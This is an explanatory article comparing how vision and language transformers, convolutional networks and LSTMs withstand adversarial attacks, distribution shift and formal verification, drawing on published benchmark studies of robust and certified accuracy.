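# Robustness and Verifiability of Transformers Compared with Convolutional and Recurrent Networks

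## What changed when transformers replaced convolutional and recurrent networks?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. It alternates linear steps, which multiply inputs by weights and add up the results, with nonlinear steps, without which the whole network would reduce to a single linear map. Two designs dominated for most of the 2010s. Convolutional networks (CNNs) process images by applying the same small filters at every position. Recurrent networks (RNNs) read a sequence step by step, updating a stored state as they go; the best-known form is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a translation network with neither convolution nor recurrence, in which every position of a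 sequence draws directly on every other. Transformers soon became standard for language tasks, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a nearly unmodified one, the vision transformer (ViT), could match the best convolutional networks on images.

An attacker can make convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers err by deliberately choosing a change to the input that a person would hardly notice. Whether transformers made this problem better or worse depends on what one compares: how easily an attacker can fool the network, how easily anyone can prove that no attack within stated limits would succeed, or what guarantees people have obtained for models of useful size. These comparisons can give different answers, since a network may withstand every known attack even though no known method can prove it robust.

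### One layer of each

The VGG networks of Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, are among the simplest convolutional networks. Each filter covers a 3×3 window. At every position, the layer multiplies the numbers in the window by the filter's weights, sums them, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two stacked layers respond to a 5×5 window of the original image and three to a 7×7 window, so the network combines information from distant pixels only in its deeper layers. After some of these layers, a max-pooling layer keeps the largest of four neighbouring values. ReLU and max-pooling are the only nonlinear operations up to the final scores, and both are piecewise linear. As long as the same ReLUs stay on and max-pooling selects the same entries, the scores are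 an exact linear function of the pixels.

An LSTM has a different kind of nonlinearity. Write $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, $y_{t-1}$ for the previous output and $c_{t-1}$ for the memory cell. In the standard form that Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out, leaving aside some optional connections, one step first computes a candidate $z_t$ and three gates (input $i_t$, forget $f_t$, output $o_t$). Each is a linear function of $x_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ followed by a squashing function: tanh, with range −1 to 1, for the candidate, and the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$, with range 0 to 1, for the gates. Then

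$$c_t = z_t \odot i_t + c_{t-1} \odot f_t, \qquad y_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t,$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A forget gate of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of the old memory. Both factors in these products depend on the input, so an attacker who alters a word moves both at once.

A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. In text a token is a word or part of one. In a ViT it is a square patch of the image: a 224×224 picture cut into 16×16 patches gives 196 tokens, plus one extra token from which the network reads off the class. Since attention by itself ignores order, the network adds a position vector to each token. Three linear maps then turn every token into a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d the length of a query, an attention head computes

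$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

The head scores every token by taking the dot product of its key with one token's query, then divides the scores by √d so that they don't grow with the vectors' dimension d. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for the querying token is the weighted average of all the tokens' values. If the second score rises from 1 to 2, the weights become roughly 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so a change in one score shifts every weight. Several heads run in parallel (eight in the original design), and a linear map mixes their results.

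Next, a feed-forward part applies a linear map, a nonlinearity and another linear map to each token separately. Vaswani and colleagues used a ReLU as the nonlinearity. ViT uses the GELU, which *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines as xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The GELU looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, but it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and is curved everywhere. The block adds each part's input to its output through a residual connection.

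Each part of a ViT block also begins with layer normalization. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) defines this as subtracting the mean μ of a vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation σ, then applying a learned gain and shift. Batch normalization, an older method used in many CNNs, computes its mean and standard deviation over many training examples and fixes them after training, so it is linear in the finished network. Layer normalization recomputes μ and σ for each input, and dividing by σ can magnify small differences. For example, the vectors (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) are close together but normalize to (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

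| Building block | Nonlinear operations | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer | ReLU, max-pooling | piecewise linear |
| LSTM step | sigmoid, tanh, gate times candidate, gate times memory | smooth squashing functions, and products with a squashed gate as one factor |
| Transformer block | query times key, softmax, weight times value, layer normalization, GELU | products of input-dependent quantities, exponentials, divisions, a smooth curve |

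Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They identified two main obstacles: transformers multiply and divide pairs of varying quantities, and each token's output depends on all tokens at once. Vaswani and colleagues had presented this dependence as an advantage, because a signal crosses a sequence of n tokens in a constant number of steps in a self-attention layer, compared with up to n steps in a recurrent layer and about log n in a stack of dilated convolutions. An attacker's change to one token can also reach the other tokens' outputs in a constant number of steps.

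Few of the features in the transformer's row of the table are unique to transformers, though. Ba and colleagues designed layer normalization largely for recurrent networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the GELU on convolutional networks, where it cut the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 8.16% to 7.89%. Researchers were adding attention to recurrent networks before 2017. So an experiment that compares a transformer with a CNN may really be comparing two activation functions or two ways of normalizing, unless the experimenters matched them.

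### Size and data are separate variables

Transformers also arrived along with a great increase in scale, so the effects of the architecture are hard to separate from those of scale. In language, *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compared a one-layer LSTM classifier with the large version of BERT, a transformer first trained on a large body of general text and then adapted to each task. BERT had 349 times as many parameters. It scored 94.9% on movie-review sentences, against 86.7% for the LSTM with ordinary training. Because the models also differed in size and pretraining, these scores don't show how much of the difference comes from attention.

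Parameter counts kept growing after *BERT* (2018). A year later, ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported the release of the full GPT-2, a text-generating transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. Mistral Large 4, a current model with downloadable weights, has a trillion, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), and NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. These totals can overstate the computation behind one output, because some models activate only a fraction of their weights at a time. Trinity-Large-Thinking, for example, has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion of them per token, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*.

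For images, the order is much less tidy, as shown by comparing the ViT paper with the model list of Keras, a deep-learning software library.

| Model | Architecture | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 25.6 million | Keras |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 138 million | Simonyan and Zisserman |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | convolutional | 350 million | Keras |
| ViT-B | transformer | 86 million | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
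| ViT-L | transformer | 307 million | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| LSTM classifier, without its word vectors | recurrent | 0.96 million | Tang and colleagues |
| ELMo | recurrent (LSTM) | 93.6 million | Tang and colleagues |
| BERT-base | transformer | 110 million | *BERT* |
| BERT-large | transformer | 340 million | *BERT* |
| GPT-2 | transformer | 1.5 billion | ADTmag |
| Mistral Large 4 | language model, open weights | 1 trillion | Stanciuc |

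VGG-16, from 2014, has 60% more parameters than ViT-B. ConvNeXt-XLarge is larger than ViT-L, and ELMo, a pre-trained language model made of LSTMs, is close in size to BERT-base. Parameter count is a crude measure, because about 124 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights are in three fully connected layers at the end rather than in the convolutions.

Training data varies just as much. A convolutional network assumes by design that neighbouring pixels belong together, while a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that when trained on only the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, ViT fell a few percentage points short of convolutional networks of similar size. It caught up when trained on 14 million to 300 million images. When they trained both kinds on the same 300 million images, their ImageNet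 accuracies were nearly equal, at 87.76% for ViT-L and 87.54% for a very large convolutional network, but the ViT needed far less computation. These figures measure ordinary accuracy. A comparison in which model size and training data vary along with the architecture cannot show how size and data affect robustness.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately to make the model give a wrong answer. The size of the change is usually measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The perturbation radius ε is the largest norm allowed, so it means very little unless the norm is specified. With ℓ∞ and ε = 8/255, every colour value of every pixel may move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A 224×224 colour image has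 150,528 such values, and moving all of them that far produces an ℓ2 norm of about 12. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 limits the overall change much more tightly, but it lets the attacker move a single value by 127 steps if the others stay unchanged.

This treatment is hard to apply to text because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Some researchers allow a list of substitutions, such as synonyms or typing errors. Others, including Shi and colleagues, let the vector that represents a word move within a small ball. This is mathematically convenient, but the ball includes many points that don't correspond to any word.

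Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights. They compute which direction of change in the input raises the model's error fastest, take a small step in that direction, move the result back inside the allowed radius if it has left it, and repeat. In a transfer attack, the attacker does this on a different network and then tries the finished example on the target. Transfer attacks need less access and usually succeed less often. They are also unreliable for comparing architectures, since an example built on one CNN may work on another CNN because the two are alike. If a transformer resists that example, this shows that it differs from the CNN, but not necessarily that it is hard to fool.

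The most common defence folds the attack into the training. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is on an image x with correct label y, and δ is the attacker's change. In practice a short white-box attack stands in for the inner maximum: at each training step the procedure attacks the current network and then updates the weights on the altered images. This multiplies the cost of training, and it usually costs some accuracy on unaltered images. It also gives no proof, because a short attack may miss the worst change.

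### Robust accuracy, certified accuracy and the gap between them

To prove robustness for one input, a verifier must show that the score of the correct class minus the score of each rival class stays above zero everywhere within the radius. If the minimum of this margin is positive for every rival, no adversarial example exists there. Shi and colleagues note that computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network, so the running time of every known exact method can explode with the network's size. Most verifiers therefore compute a lower bound, a number guaranteed to be no higher than the minimum. If the true minimum is 0.3, a tight bound of 0.1 proves that it is positive, but a loose bound of −0.4 does not, even though the network is equally robust in both cases.

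Over a whole test set, this yields two different scores. If a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 images and the strongest available attack succeeds on 35 of those, its robust accuracy is 55%. If a verifier then proves 40 of the remaining 55 safe, its certified accuracy is 40%. The true figure is at least 40%, because those images have proofs, and at most 55%, because the network is known to fail on 45. The other 15 images are undecided. If a stronger attack breaks 6 of them and a better verifier proves 5 safe, the range narrows to between 45% and 49%, even though the network has not changed.

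Now suppose that a transformer also reaches 55% robust accuracy, but the verifier can certify only 10%. The transformer's true robust accuracy may be anywhere from 10% to 55%. The low certified figure may reflect only loose bounds on attention, so it does not show that the transformer is the more fragile of the two.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it decides every case given enough time. The bounding method just described is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes returns "unknown". Splitting the problem into smaller and smaller cases can make it complete for some kinds of network, though this may take impractically long. An attack, by contrast, can only disprove a property, and a failed attack leaves the question open.

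Verifier builders treat unsoundness, or giving a wrong answer, as far worse than failing to answer. In the annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The rules also had to address rounding, which the usual notion of soundness leaves out. Many verifiers reason about a network as if it ran on exact real numbers, but computers round at every operation, so an input very near the boundary between two classes can fall on one side in the proof and on the other in the running program.

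## Are vision transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks?

Without adversarial training, both vision transformers and convolutional networks can be fooled on practically every image by an attacker who may change each colour value by up to 4/255. Researchers disagree about which is more robust to smaller changes, which is more robust after adversarial training, and which copes better with images that differ from the training set without any attack. The answer varies among these cases, and it changed when researchers began comparing networks of similar size and training.

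### The first comparisons

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that other groups had trained and published, using 1,000 ImageNet test images for each. The first attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated white-box procedure from the previous section, with 40 steps. The second was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one that searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

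| Network | Type | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | hybrid | 84.0% | 45.5% | 27.7% |
| Swin-S | transformer, local attention | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d) | convolutional | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% |
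| VGG-16 | convolutional | 71.6% | 26.3% | 16.7% |

ResNet-50 is the usual reference CNN, a stack of convolutions with residual connections. The Swin transformer computes attention only inside small windows, which shift from layer to layer. ConvNeXt is a CNN that uses much of the transformer's design, including GELU, layer normalization and larger filters, but not attention.

The plain transformers performed far better, but the radius is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale, finer than an ordinary image file can store. At a radius of 0.01, or two and a half steps, AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to 0.1% or less.

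*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a radius of 0.3/255, ViT-B/16 misclassified 63.6% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 86.3%. At 1/255, the figures were 97.5% and 99.5%. The paper also reports that the order sometimes flips at the smallest radius, 0.1/255, but its figures include images the networks misclassified before the attack. At that radius, a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet misclassified 44.9% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 35.8%. Before the attack, they misclassified 20.8% and 7.0%, so the attack itself caused errors on fewer images for the ViT (24.1%) than for ResNet-50 (28.8%).

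Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, concluded that transformers offer no additional security against white-box attacks. They attacked three ViTs, two ordinary ResNets and two large pretrained CNNs from the Big Transfer (BiT) family on ImageNet, and the two strongest attacks reduced all seven to 0% accuracy. This doesn't contradict the result by Shao and colleagues, because the radius was 0.062, which is 62 times the one in the table above. Transformers tended to need a somewhat larger change before they failed, but all the models failed at the radii normally used for testing.

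### Weak attacks and vanishing gradients

Measured robust accuracy can exceed the true figure by more for some architectures than for others. In the table above, Swin-S looks much more robust than ResNet-50 under PGD (40.0% against 28.2%) but is less robust under the stronger AutoAttack (7.9% against 13.2%). The plain ViTs' lead grew under AutoAttack.

One-step attacks can make a CNN look much more robust than a vision transformer even when a stronger attack defeats both. Mahmood and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a large BiT network, which is a CNN, kept 85.2% accuracy under a single-step gradient attack, while ViT-L/16 kept 56.3%. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes multiple steps, their accuracy was 0.0% and 1.2%, respectively.

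An attack can also fail because the gradient it follows has nearly vanished. Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two tokens whose scores differ by 20. The softmax gives the lower-scoring token a weight of about two billionths, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is just as small. The gradient is therefore almost zero, even though a large enough change in the score would shift nearly all the weight to that token. Sigmoids are also flat at both ends, and a ReLU that is off passes back a gradient of exactly zero. If one architecture saturates more often than another, it will look more robust under gradient attacks even if it isn't.

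Some attacks can test whether a model only appears robust because its gradients are hidden. Square Attack is in AutoAttack partly because it needs no gradient. Mahmood and colleagues also ran an attack designed to get around hidden gradients, and it left ViT-B/16 with 7.3% accuracy on ImageNet, whereas ordinary PGD left it with 0.0%. So at that radius, the transformer's attention layers did not obscure any gradient information that PGD needed.

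### Frequencies and shift invariance

The most common explanation for why a transformer might need a larger change relies on the fact that any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. If CNNs depend more on fine texture, a faint, noise-like change should disturb them more.

Shao and colleagues computed a PGD perturbation, split it into frequencies and added only some of them to the image. As the radius grew from 0.001 to 0.01, the low-frequency part alone lowered the accuracy of both networks about equally, from 75.0% to 59.0% for ResNet-50 and from 71.9% to 55.8% for ViT-B/16. The high-frequency part lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.7% to 3.3%, but ViT-B/16's only from 66.3% to 33.4%. Putting convolutional layers in front of a ViT raised its accuracy on unperturbed images and made it more sensitive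 to high frequencies, as the hybrid in the table suggests. Benz and colleagues filtered the images instead of the perturbations. Removing high frequencies lowered the accuracy of CNNs faster, and removing low frequencies lowered that of ViTs faster.

In these experiments, though, Shao and colleagues filtered each change after computing it, so they didn't optimize the low-frequency part to cause errors by itself. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) attacked the image's waves directly. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Their attack adjusts the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels, and looks for the smallest overall change that still causes an error.

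The pixel attack was the strongest of the three against ResNets, and the phase attack was the strongest against ViTs and Swin. When attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but less robust to magnitude and phase changes. Restricting the phase attack to high frequencies made it more effective against ResNet-50 and least effective against ViT-B. So the usual pixel attacks, which mostly change high frequencies, happen to exploit a weakness of CNNs, and an attacker who knows that the target is a transformer can use a phase attack instead.

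Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where more decibels mean a smaller change to the image. At 40 dB the typical pixel moves by about 2.5 steps out of 255. Under a one-step attack, DeiT-S, a small ViT, was more robust than both ResNets above 40 dB and about equal to them at 30 to 35 dB. At 45 to 50 dB and above, some of the transformers were also no longer at a disadvantage against phase and magnitude attacks. So models can rank differently at different attack strengths. DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet than like the other transformers. The researchers attributed this to its training, in which it learned partly by imitating a CNN. A version trained without that teacher was most vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other ViTs.

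More recent work mostly finds the same split. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) ranks vision transformers above most CNNs on a measure of which frequencies a model's predictions rely on, but notes that the best CNNs, such as EfficientNet, can be comparably robust. The measure does not test attacks aimed at low frequencies. The survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that ViT, DeiT and Swin lose accuracy more steeply than ResNets under subtle phase changes.

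Benz and colleagues' second explanation is shift invariance. A CNN applies the same filters across the whole image, so it recognizes a pattern wherever it appears, and an attacker can place copies of a misleading pattern all over the image. They illustrated this with a toy problem with two training images, one of a vertical black stripe on grey and one of a horizontal stripe. They trained three networks of just under 5 million parameters each. The smallest successful change they found had an ℓ2 norm of 12.6 for the CNN, 25.1 for a fully connected network and 27.8 for a ViT. The change that fooled the CNN consisted of faint stripes repeated across the whole picture, while the one that fooled the fully connected network was mainly a single stripe in the middle. The example illustrates the mechanism, but with only two images it can't show how much of the difference on real photographs comes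 from shift invariance, and Benz and colleagues themselves call the link vague.

### Matching the size and the training

All the networks so far came from public collections, so they differed in much more than architecture. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters to a ViT-B with 86 million, and had trained them on different data in different ways. They instead chose DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, and trained it and ResNet-50 on ImageNet alone for 100 passes through the data. The two networks reached almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, 76.8% and 76.9%.

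At the tiny radius of 0.001, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. This gap of about four points compares with about 35 between ViT-S and ResNet-50 in the earlier table. At 4/255, both models had 0%. Shao and colleagues also tested a published DeiT-S that had learned from a CNN teacher, and measured 43.1% at 0.001. Two training runs of nearly the same transformer therefore differ by 21 points, about five times the difference between the transformer and the CNN in the matched comparison.

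The details of a recipe matter most in adversarial training. Bai and colleagues trained both networks against one-step attacks with a radius of 4/255, then tested them with much stronger attacks.

| Network | Activation | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

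With its usual ReLU, the CNN is nine points behind the transformer under AutoAttack. Replacing the ReLU with the transformer's GELU narrows the gap to a hundredth of a point, so most of attention's apparent advantage came from the activation function. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at a corner, which means the slope at one point doesn't reliably predict what happens a short distance away. A training attack that relies on that slope produces weak adversarial examples, and the network learns little from them. A smooth activation gives the attack better directions, and the network trains on stronger examples.

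The other factors were harder to equalize. DeiT normally trains with heavy data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. RandAugment distorts them, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another. Without augmentation, DeiT-S overfits in ordinary training. But when Bai and colleagues combined full augmentation with adversarial examples, the images became too hard to learn from, and DeiT-S had about 4% accuracy against a five-step attack. Gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten passes through the training data raised this to about 44%.

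Augmentation can also prepare a model for a particular attack by exposing it to similar changes during training. CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% against an attack that pastes textured patches into the image, compared with 47.7% for DeiT-S.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, posed a similar problem. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights. AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, adapts the rate to each weight, which helps because gradients in attention layers differ greatly in size. Training DeiT-S with the CNN recipe, which uses SGD and no heavy augmentation, lowered its accuracy under the 100-step attack from 40.3% to 31.9%. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW. Using either recipe for both models would therefore have handicapped one of them.

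The main disagreement about method is whether to train both architectures with the same settings or tune each separately. Shao and colleagues defended their use of published models by arguing that a common setting may suit one architecture better, so it is fairer to compare each at its best. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) made the same complaint about the matched experiment in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, because cutting the training short had made DeiT noticeably worse than it normally is. Matching isolates a cause, while separate tuning shows what a user would get, so the two methods can give different results without either being wrong. However, separate tuning is only fair if both architectures are tuned with equal effort.

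### After better adversarial training

For some time nobody had put that effort into transformers. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) started from XCiT-S, a transformer variant whose attention compares channels (the separate entries of the token vectors) instead of tokens. With ordinary training, XCiT-S has an accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 76.0% for ResNet-50. After adversarial training with the usual transformer recipe, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 28.7%, compared with 35.5% for the GELU version of ResNet-50.

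They then searched for a better training recipe, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet to save compute. They tried all sixteen combinations of four heavy augmentations. Robust accuracy was highest with only basic flips, crops and colour changes, 3.84 points above the result with all four heavy augmentations. Adversarial examples seem to regularize the model as augmentation does in ordinary training. The final recipe also raised the attack radius gradually at the start of training and used a stronger penalty on large weights (weight decay).

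On the full ImageNet, this raised the robust accuracy of XCiT-S by 13.1 points to about 41.8%, clearly ahead of the ResNet-50. Larger models reached up to 47.6% robust accuracy, with 73.8% accuracy on unaltered images. This was the best result at the time on RobustBench, a public ranking and library of adversarially trained models.

Debenedetti and colleagues traced part of the gain to the attacks used in training. Throughout training, short attacks did more damage to the transformer trained with the light recipe than to the same transformer trained with the usual recipe or to a conventional CNN. As with the GELU, stronger attacks during training led to a more robust network.

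This result makes the earlier tie harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues had trained DeiT-S with heavy augmentation, which now seems to have hurt it. When they removed the augmentation, they also changed the optimizer, so they couldn't isolate the effect of lighter augmentation. Their transformer may have been less well tuned than the CNN it tied with. But Debenedetti and colleagues found that the light recipe also improved ConvNeXt, a far more modern CNN than ResNet-50, so its benefit isn't limited to attention-based models. The choice of transformer also mattered, since XCiT did considerably better than DeiT under adversarial training. Differences within each family are therefore about as large as the difference between the families.

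The question was still unsettled in 2026. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a series of studies, including the matched comparison of 2021, new training strategies for ViTs from Mo and colleagues in 2022, and a regularization method from Dingeto and Kim in 2024 that made ViTs more robust than CNNs. It notes that this work is largely empirical and does not analyse what attention does during adversarial training. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L), all adversarially trained at 4/255 with three-step PGD. This selection shows that strong robust models of both kinds are now available off the shelf, but it isn't evidence that the two families are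 equally robust, because the even split may simply reflect what the study needed.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Transformers kept a lead for longer on tests of distribution shift, where the images change but the changes aren't chosen to cause errors. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, snow and similar corruptions at several strengths. ImageNet-A contains unaltered but difficult photographs. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces an object's texture while keeping its shape.

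Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S kept its advantage over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A even when they matched the training. DeiT-S scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%, which their best recipe for ResNet-50 raised only to 6.3%. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S did not close the gap either (5.2%), whereas a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 still reached 10.9%. They concluded that the advantage comes from the self-attention-like architecture.

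Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) agreed in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* and proposed a mechanism. An attention head averages the values of tokens that match its query, so similar patches form groups and noise that differs from patch to patch partly cancels. They showed that, under mild assumptions, self-attention has the same form as one step of an algorithm for the information bottleneck problem, which is to compress a noisy input while keeping what is informative about the clean one. When they fed in random noise, its size shrank more from block to block in a ViT than in a ResNet-50. Averaging reduces noise that is independent across patches, but an attacker can coordinate the changes to all patches, so this argument does not extend to adversarial examples.

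In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 started at 38.8% accuracy. DeiT's training recipe raised it to 43.9%, a simple attention mechanism that reweights channels raised it to 50.1%, and a different way of shrinking the image between stages raised it to 52.1%. A ViT-S with the same recipe and nearly the same accuracy on uncorrupted images scored 58.0%. They then built fully attentional networks, which apply attention to channels as well as tokens, and the small version reached 64.5%.

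The case for attention was much weaker against ConvNeXt, however. The smallest ConvNeXt scored 59.1% on corrupted images, and DeiT-S scored 58.1%. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that DeiT-S has fewer parameters and keeps a larger share of its ordinary accuracy, but the difference in that share is small (72.7% versus 72.0%). Swin-T, which also uses attention, scored 55.4%.

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), written with two members of the 2021 team, reversed the 2021 team's conclusion about attention. The researchers gave CNNs three features of transformers other than attention. They cut the image into 16×16 patches at the input, enlarged the filters from 3×3 to as much as 11×11, and kept only one activation and one normalization layer per block. All the networks trained with the same 300-pass DeiT recipe and needed about the same amount of computation.

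| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| CNN before the changes | 79.7% | 12.9% | 47.9 | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| The same CNN after the changes | 79.2% | 20.2% | 40.9 | 48.7% | 35.2% |

The modified CNN beat DeiT-S on all four shifted datasets without using attention. Patches alone accounted for a good part of the improvement. In another CNN from the same study, they raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6% to 17.0% but lowered it by about one point on ordinary images. The earlier finding that training could not explain the gap still stands. The gap comes from parts of the architecture that a CNN can adopt.

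Pinto and colleagues compared the strongest models of each family, all pretrained on the larger 14-million-image collection and each trained with the method preferred for it. The largest ConvNeXt scored 61.1% on ImageNet-A, the large Swin 59.5% and ViT-L 47.1%. The order was the same on ImageNet-R, at 66.0%, 64.2% and 61.5%. ViT-L depended on texture far less than the others, but the Swin models depended on it more than ConvNeXt did.

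Results on other aspects of reliability were equally mixed. ViTs were the best calibrated on ordinary images, meaning their confidence most closely matched how often they were right, while Swin-L was the best calibrated on shifted images. ViT-L and the largest ConvNeXt were almost equally good at telling images of unknown classes from images of known ones. Pinto and colleagues found no overall winner. They also report that RobustART, a 2021 benchmark by Tang, Gong and colleagues, found that CNNs did better than transformers on naturally shifted images.

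One experiment tested whether attention leads a network to use more of the image. Each training image combined a handwritten digit and a small photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. After training, replacing the photographs at random left accuracy between 95% and 100% for every network. Replacing the digits instead reduced accuracy to about 48%, no better than guessing, for all the CNNs and transformers except ViT-L, which scored 53%. Although attention connects every patch to every other, the transformers had learned the same shortcut as the CNNs, relying on the digit and ignoring the photograph.

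## Which input changes affect attention differently from convolution?

Two networks can be about equally robust to one kind of input change and differ widely on another. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, tested an adversarially trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50. Under small changes to the whole image (ℓ∞, 4/255), accuracy was 35.6% for DeiT-S and 36.7% for ResNet-50. When the attacker could change any 100 pixels by any amount, accuracy was 24.5% for DeiT-S and 5.7% for ResNet-50. Without adversarial training, the convolutional network is often the more robust one if the changed pixels form one small square. Part of the reason is that a single attention layer can spread a local change to the whole image, while a single convolution spreads it only to nearby positions.

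### How far a local change reaches

A convolution uses the same weights for every image and spreads a local change slowly. After ten layers of 3×3 filters, a change at one position has reached only a 21×21 area. Pooling speeds this up, but a change in one corner still needs several layers to reach the opposite corner.

An attention head computes its weights from the image itself, so changing one token can also change how much every other token counts. Take a head with 196 tokens whose scores are all equal, and raise one token's score by s. Its weight becomes

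$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+195}.$$

| Increase in score | Weight of that token | Weight of each other token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 0.49% |
| 5 | 43% | 0.29% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.0045% |

If one token's attention score rises by 10 for every query, the head's output at every position is nearly a copy of that token's value vector. The residual connection still carries the original tokens forward, so an attacker usually has to raise the score in more than one head.

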